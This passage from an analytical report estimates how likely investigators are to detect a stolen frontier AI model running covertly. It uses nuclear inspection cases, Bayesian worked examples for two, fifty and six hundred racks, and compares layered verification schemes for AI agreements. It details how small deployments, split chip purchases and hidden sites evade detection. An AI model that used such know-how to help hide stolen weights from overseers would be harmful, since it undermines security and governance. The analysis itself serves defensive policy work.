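Formal inspections have a mixed record. Baker's review found that several treaty systems had no known major failures. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, focused on the facilities that states had declared, especially before the 1990s, and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The weapons programmes that used these undeclared facilities all ended or became known before they produced a weapon.

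Four well-known cases show how long discovery took. The dates are approximate, and agencies may have known earlier than they admitted.

| Programme | Size | Start | Discovery | Years hidden | What exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq's magnetic enrichment of uranium | Thousands of staff, and a main plant planned for 90 separators | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Defeat in war, a defector and inspections |
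| Natanz, Iran | Underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | 2000 | 2002 | 2 | An Iranian opposition group in exile |
| Fordow, Iran | Tunnels for about 3,000 centrifuges | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence agencies |
| Al Kibar, Syria | One reactor, in a building about 47 metres square | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs taken inside the building |

Iraq's programme is the most relevant to a stolen model running at a known data centre. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear complex in the 1980s, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same site. After the 1991 Gulf War, a defector described the programme and inspectors photographed trucks carrying away its huge magnets, and Iraq then admitted to the programme.

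The two years for Natanz count only from the start of construction. Iran had been working on centrifuges since the mid-1980s, so the programme as a whole stayed undeclared for about 17 years. US officials later said they had known about Fordow for some time before they announced it. Iran wrote to the IAEA about the site a few days before that announcement, apparently because it had learned that the site had been discovered.

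Al Kibar is the clearest example of what inside evidence can add to satellite images. The building covered about 2,200 square metres, close to the floor area of a 10 MW data centre. US analysts had seen it from above but could not tell what it was for. In 2007, Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building that showed a reactor under construction, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it that September.

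These cases can't provide a detection rate, because nobody can count the programmes that remain undiscovered. The projects were also much easier to find than a few racks of chips. Enriching uranium takes rare materials, equipment that few companies make, and large plants with no other plausible use, whereas a stolen model runs on chips that thousands of companies buy for ordinary work. A stolen model is also useful within weeks, while these nuclear programmes needed years to produce a weapon. Even two years, the shortest time in the table, is more than three times the head start of four to seven months that a stolen model might give.

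A small deployment is more like a hidden store of finished nuclear weapons. In a 2005 study, the US National Academies judged that satellites and other remote sensors would probably not find such a store. Radiation from the material is detectable only within about 100 metres, and trucks could move the weapons without an escort. The Academies thought intercepted communications might reveal suspicious activity.

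Investigators looking for a stolen model have one advantage over those who searched for nuclear sites: the theft happens on someone else's computers, so the developer may have records that point to a suspect. But nuclear treaties do not require intelligence agencies to share what they know, and Baker describes such sharing as voluntary, informal and inconsistent. A private AI company has even less claim to an agency's secrets, and might never learn that an agency had seen signs of the theft.

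### Signs in the thief's conduct

A thief who gains a much better model may start to achieve more, and outsiders might notice the improvement without finding the site. But each likely sign also has explanations that don't involve stolen weights.

| Sign | Other explanations | What would make it more suspicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hacking group suddenly exploits many unknown software flaws | It uses an open model, or reaches a closed one through false accounts | Only the stolen model is known to find such flaws |
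| A laboratory's research speeds up sharply | New methods, staff or chips, or distillation | The change follows soon after a known theft |
| An organisation stops paying for outside AI services | It has switched to an open model or tightened its security rules | Its staff still do work that open models can't |
| AI researchers stop publishing | Commercial secrecy, or lawful classified work | They have joined a unit linked to the theft |

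The first sign is most informative when the developer has not yet released the model, because nobody outside the company should have access to it. Once the model is on sale, false accounts become a more likely explanation than theft. The sign also becomes less useful within months, as open models catch up.

Research output is harder to interpret. There was a dispute, for example, over whether Kimi K3 owed its quality to distillation. Baker and colleagues note that it may be hard to tell quickly whether a scientific or military advance came from ordinary work, permitted AI or forbidden AI. The effects may also stay hidden if an organisation uses the model only internally, for example to improve its own AI.

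Scher and Thiergart expect public discussion, scientific studies and economic statistics to reveal when a country earns large returns from AI. These sources could help detect a stolen model used by millions of workers, but use on that scale would be conspicuous anyway. A team of 20 using the model would not affect any national statistic. Its work might not become visible until it carried out a successful attack.

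### Published estimates of detection

There appears to be no published estimate of the probability of detecting covert use of a stolen model. The closest figures concern international agreements to limit AI development, and they rest on much more favourable assumptions.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. The estimate assumes that the two governments have agreed to control the chip supply together and audit each other's data centres, which they have not done. Investigators would find most chips in huge data centres and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

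The estimate also measures a share of chips, not the probability of catching a particular project. The other 1.5% would be about 300,000 of the frontier chips Epoch AI has counted, and a small team needs only one rack.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, is more confident about detection. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that an evader would be "highly unlikely" to keep a training operation secret if it were spread across many sites while an international agreement was in force. But a thief could run a stolen model without many sites or a long training run, and could do it in a country that had not signed such an agreement.

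The AI Futures Project also calculates that a covert effort using the remaining 1.5% of computing power would need more than a decade to build AI that gave it a decisive advantage. That delay is one reason the group thinks its plan could tolerate some hidden chips. An effort that started with a stolen frontier model could skip much of the early work, so the same number of hidden chips would be more dangerous.

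## Combining the evidence in three worked cases

An analyst will seldom have one finding that settles whether an organisation is running a stolen model. More often, the analyst has several weak clues and must judge how much they prove together. Even clues that look strong individually can prove very little if few organisations run stolen models.

### False alarms in a large search

Suppose one of the world's estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres is secretly running a stolen model. A test flags 90% of sites that run a stolen model and 1% of those that don't. An analyst who tested every site would have a 90% chance of flagging the right one, but would also get about 100 to 300 false alarms. Any flagged site would therefore have less than a 1% chance of running the stolen model.

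A 90% detection rate is generous. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that IAEA assessments give a similar rate for covert nuclear weapons work, and the IAEA can send inspectors into nuclear plants.

A second test of the same accuracy helps a great deal if its mistakes have nothing to do with the first test's mistakes, because it then clears 99% of the false alarms:

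| Tests that flag the site | Chance that the real site is still on the list | False alarms left | Chance that a site on the list is the real one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 100 to 300 | 0.3 to 0.9% |
| 2 | 81% | 1 to 3 | 21 to 45% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.01 to 0.03 | 96 to 99% |

The second column falls because each test is another opportunity to discard the right site.

This calculation is quicker with odds. The test flags real cases 90 times as often as it flags others, so each positive result multiplies the odds by 90. With 10,000 sites, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. They rise to about 1 to 111 after one positive result and 1 to 1.2 after two.

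Multiplying this way is correct only if the tests fail for different reasons. Suppose the first test looks for chillers in satellite images and the second looks for a steady load in electricity records. A cold-storage warehouse has both, so both tests are likely to flag it wrongly. If the second test wrongly flags half of the first test's false alarms, 50 to 150 false alarms remain, and a site that both tests flag has only a 0.5 to 1.6% chance of being the right one.

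Tests can also miss the same site for the same reason. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and power records as independent, which is reasonable for a 4 MW site. At 0.2 MW, though, neither the cooling equipment nor the load is unusual, and there are few staff or purchases to trace. Small size weakens nearly every method that starts from outside the building, so adding more of them helps less than the table suggests.

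Another limit is that most methods look for data centres or AI chips, which lawful sites also have. Better tests of the same kind can't remove this limit. If 1,000 (an invented number) of 20,000 data centres held AI chips, a perfect test for AI chips would raise the chance of having found the right site from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 1,000, and ten more tests for AI chips wouldn't raise it further.

A good lead can help an analyst more than an extra test. If the developer discovers the theft and the evidence points to an organisation with 50 data centres, a site flagged by a single test has a 65% chance of being the right one. If the analyst is only half sure of the organisation, the chance falls to 48%. These results depend on the starting estimate, which is a judgement. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's leadership seems to see hacking as one of many ways to acquire American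 technology, which is a reason to take theft seriously but doesn't show how often it happens.

### More months, more chances

Serving a model leaves fresh traces every month. If the chance of detection is p in each month and the months are independent, then over n months:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The values of p below are illustrations, not estimates. Four and seven months are the low and high ends of the head start that a stolen model might give over open ones.

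| Monthly chance | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4% | 7% | 11% | 30% |
| 5% | 19% | 30% | 46% | 84% |
| 20% | 59% | 79% | 93% | over 99% |

The right-hand column overstates the chance of detection for a method that keeps failing for the same reason. If a satellite image shows nothing unusual about a building in March, the April image probably won't either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a method can't detect the site at all, and that otherwise it has a 10% chance of detecting it each month. The overall chance of detection in the first month is 5%, as in the middle row, but the chance within 36 months is 49% instead of 84%, and it can never exceed 50%.

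False alarms also accumulate. If each innocent site has a 1% chance of triggering an alarm each month, independent of earlier months, about 11% will have triggered at least one within a year. An analyst who waits for more evidence therefore has to check whether each month adds a new kind of evidence or only repeats the same kind.

### The three cases

The cases below use GB200 racks and the same prices and overheads as before.

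| Case | Racks | Chips | H100-equivalents | Facility power | Cost of chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of a government data centre | 2 | 144 | 364 | 0.4 MW | $10 million |
| Purpose-built site | 50 | 3,600 | 9,100 | 9 to 10.5 MW | $250 million |
| National service | 600 | 43,200 | 109,000 | 108 to 126 MW | $3 billion |

### Two racks in a government data centre

The analyst already knows where this building is. If it draws 5 MW, the two racks account for about 8% of its load, and many buildings' loads vary by more than that with the weather. Images and power records therefore add almost no evidence.

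Purchase records might show that the building has AI chips, but those chips may not be for running a frontier language model. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists Chinese public contracts that involve restricted chips, including one at Minzu University of China for a facial-recognition server in a classroom project.

A military building would be no easier to interpret. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which draws on thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, found that the military was buying American chips, as well as models trained on them or distilled from American models. If an analyst found such chips running a model that answered much like an American one, these purchases could explain both facts.

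Only inside evidence is likely to show which model is running. Suppose the developer has reported a theft, and investigators are confident that one of an agency's 20 data centres is running the model. The analyst might then reason as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Each site starts with a 1 in 20 chance, or odds of 1 to 19.
2. Purchase records show AI racks at one site. If half of the agency's other sites also have them, the odds for this site double to 2 to 19, a chance of about 10%.
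3. An engineer there tells an investigator that the agency has a frontier model it never trained. If such a report is ten times as likely at the right site as at a wrong one, the odds become 20 to 19, or 51%.
4. The engineer supplies part of the model file, and the developer finds that it matches the original. A match by chance is so unlikely that the identity of the model is no longer in serious doubt.

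After the third step, the analyst can be only slightly more than 50% confident that the site is using the stolen model, even with an engineer inside the building as a source, because the engineer may be mistaken about where the model came from or may be lying. If the analyst can't get the model file, the next best evidence would be a correct response to a passphrase that the developer had planted in the model. If the file turned out to be an openly published model, the case against this site would fail.

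If the developer hasn't noticed the theft, the analyst can't take the first step and would have no reason to single out this agency. AI racks in a government building would be unremarkable. The analyst would probably conclude that the site exists and may hold AI chips, without reaching a view on the model.

### Fifty racks in a purpose-built site

This site is near the 10 MW level where detection from above drops sharply. The analyst could learn more from an image if the operator had installed cooling towers instead of the air-cooled chillers that many ordinary buildings use.

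During construction, foundations, a substation and cooling equipment appear at different times. An analyst with a location in mind can order new images at each stage, as Epoch AI does from satellite operators such as Vantor and Airbus. Electricity records would provide a second test if the analyst could get them. Together, the images and records would probably show that the building is a data centre, provided something had drawn attention to the area.

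The chips would be harder to trace. A $250 million order could leave a trail, since it is about as large as some smuggling schemes that US prosecutors have charged, but the buyer could split it among many sellers. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Server sellers who gave their stock had about 1,200 chips on average, so three such listings would supply as many chips as this site uses, though perhaps slower ones. A state with its own chip industry would not need to buy from these sellers.

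Firm evidence of 3,600 AI chips would still leave several lawful explanations. A cloud company could be renting them out, or a laboratory could be training its own model, since recent Chinese models took an estimated 7 to 42 racks to train. If the analyst could get a fast electricity meter installed, it would help distinguish training from serving. If the analyst first thought the two equally likely, a negative result from the test that Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried on simulated data would reduce the probability of training to about 4%. That result would not be evidence of theft, because serving a model is usually lawful too.

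The analyst could reasonably conclude that the site is a data centre that probably holds AI chips, but could not tell whether it runs a stolen model until someone obtained the model's answers or its weights. Staff records could make theft seem more or less likely. An organisation that had trained its own model would have engineers who worked on it, earlier versions of it and records of the training run. An organisation with a frontier model but none of these would be much more suspect, though it might have obtained the model under a secret licence.

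### A national service drawing over 100 MW

With 600 racks, a state could give agents to about 6.5 million workers on a model of Kimi's size, or about 1.3 million on one that costs five times as much to run. The site would be conspicuous. Scher and Thiergart note that some naval reactors generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might power it without the public grid, but it would still have to get rid of more than 100 MW of heat.

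Images would therefore probably reveal the site. Its design, purchases and power use would be good evidence that it houses AI chips, but none of this would show which model they are running.

In this case, the service's answers to users are more useful evidence than the building that houses its hardware. A service with millions of users can't keep its answers secret, so the developer can compare them with the stolen model's. The developer can do this even if the state spreads the 600 racks over dozens of undiscovered sites.

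A match would still be inconclusive. Suppose one of 20 plausible public services runs the stolen model. *One Token Is Enough* reports a 7.3% error rate. At that rate, a match would raise the probability that a given service runs the stolen model from 5% to 40%, assuming the 19 innocent services run unrelated models.

The result is much weaker evidence if some of the innocent services run models distilled from the original. If half of them did, and those models matched as often as a true copy, the same result would raise the chance from 5% to only 9%. Further tests of general style would not help much, because a distilled model would pass those too.

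A planted passphrase would help more. A close match would also be much harder to explain innocently if the developer had never offered the model to customers, because nobody could have distilled it in the usual way. Access to the weights, or reliable records showing that the operator had trained its own model, could settle the question.

The national service is therefore the most likely of the three cases to yield a firm conclusion, mainly because so many people can query the model.

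### Do several layers make up for weak detection?

Koopmanschap and Barten seem to disagree with Baker and colleagues about how hopeful this picture is. Both papers are about international agreements to limit AI, under which states would declare their chips and let others check them.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: preventing misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding undeclared chips. They argue that the last job becomes impossible first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Monitoring works on each chip separately, and the few factories that make advanced chips are hard to hide, but a small site looks like any other building. If inspectors can't find hidden sites, they can monitor only the chips that owners declare.

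Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the links between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. Someone who evades one layer still has to evade the others, and may need accomplices who could talk. If each layer had an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation (another invented number), the six together would expose about 88% of violations.

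The two papers differ partly because they consider different amounts of computing. Baker and colleagues cover the use of thousands of chips for several months. The national service is well within that scope, the 50 racks are near its lower edge, and the two racks are far outside it. For small deployments, Baker and colleagues think only the chip features and network taps might work. For example, every copy of the weights could be encrypted so that only monitored chips can read it, but this would not stop a thief who already has a readable copy.

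The more important difference is in access, because three of the six layers need equipment in or around the suspect's chips, and interviews need the suspect to make its staff available. Whistleblowers can come forward without the suspect's consent, though at greater risk. Only national intelligence is designed to work against an unwilling state. If nobody has noticed a theft and no agreement is in force, the 88% in the example falls to 30% for intelligence alone, or 51% if whistleblowing works equally well without cooperation.

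Inspection rights also change what an analyst can do with an uncertain finding. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate particular staff or facilities more closely, demand more intrusive checks, or in extreme cases ask for chips to be switched off during the investigation. A 51% suspicion about two racks would be enough to begin that process. Refusing to cooperate could count against the suspect under an agreement, but would reveal very little without one, because nearly any government would refuse to let foreigners examine its computers.

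An agreement could make identifying the model unnecessary. MIRI proposes that owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 GB of fast memory. Two GB200 racks exceed both limits more than twentyfold. If they were unregistered, they would violate the agreement whatever they were running, and inspectors would not need to know that the model was stolen. No such agreement exists, so the lawful explanations in all three cases remain possible.

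It is uncertain how soon states could build such a system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require them to install special hardware in the data centres and build a separate facility that both sides trusted.

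The strongest nuclear verification systems have a good record, which gives some support to the layered approach, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under them.

Politics can also remove the layers of detection that matter most. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive verification, according to an article in War on the Rocks. An AI agreement that covered only what satellites can see would apply to the national service case but not to the two racks.

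Baker and colleagues' own reasoning reduces the disagreement between the papers. They point out that a rational violator will choose the route least likely to be detected, so an agreement is only about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites but only 20% at hidden ones, a violator would use a hidden site, and the effective detection rate would be close to 20%. If Koopmanschap and Barten are right about which part fails first, extra layers at declared sites can't fix that part.

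Forecasters who assume strong inspection rights also expect inspectors to miss some chips. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, quotes the group's estimate that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before an agreement and that both governments are competent. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and it remains substantially uncertain. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier chips, so even 0.1% would be about 20,000 chips, or 280 racks. That is five times what the purpose-built site needs, but not enough for the national service.
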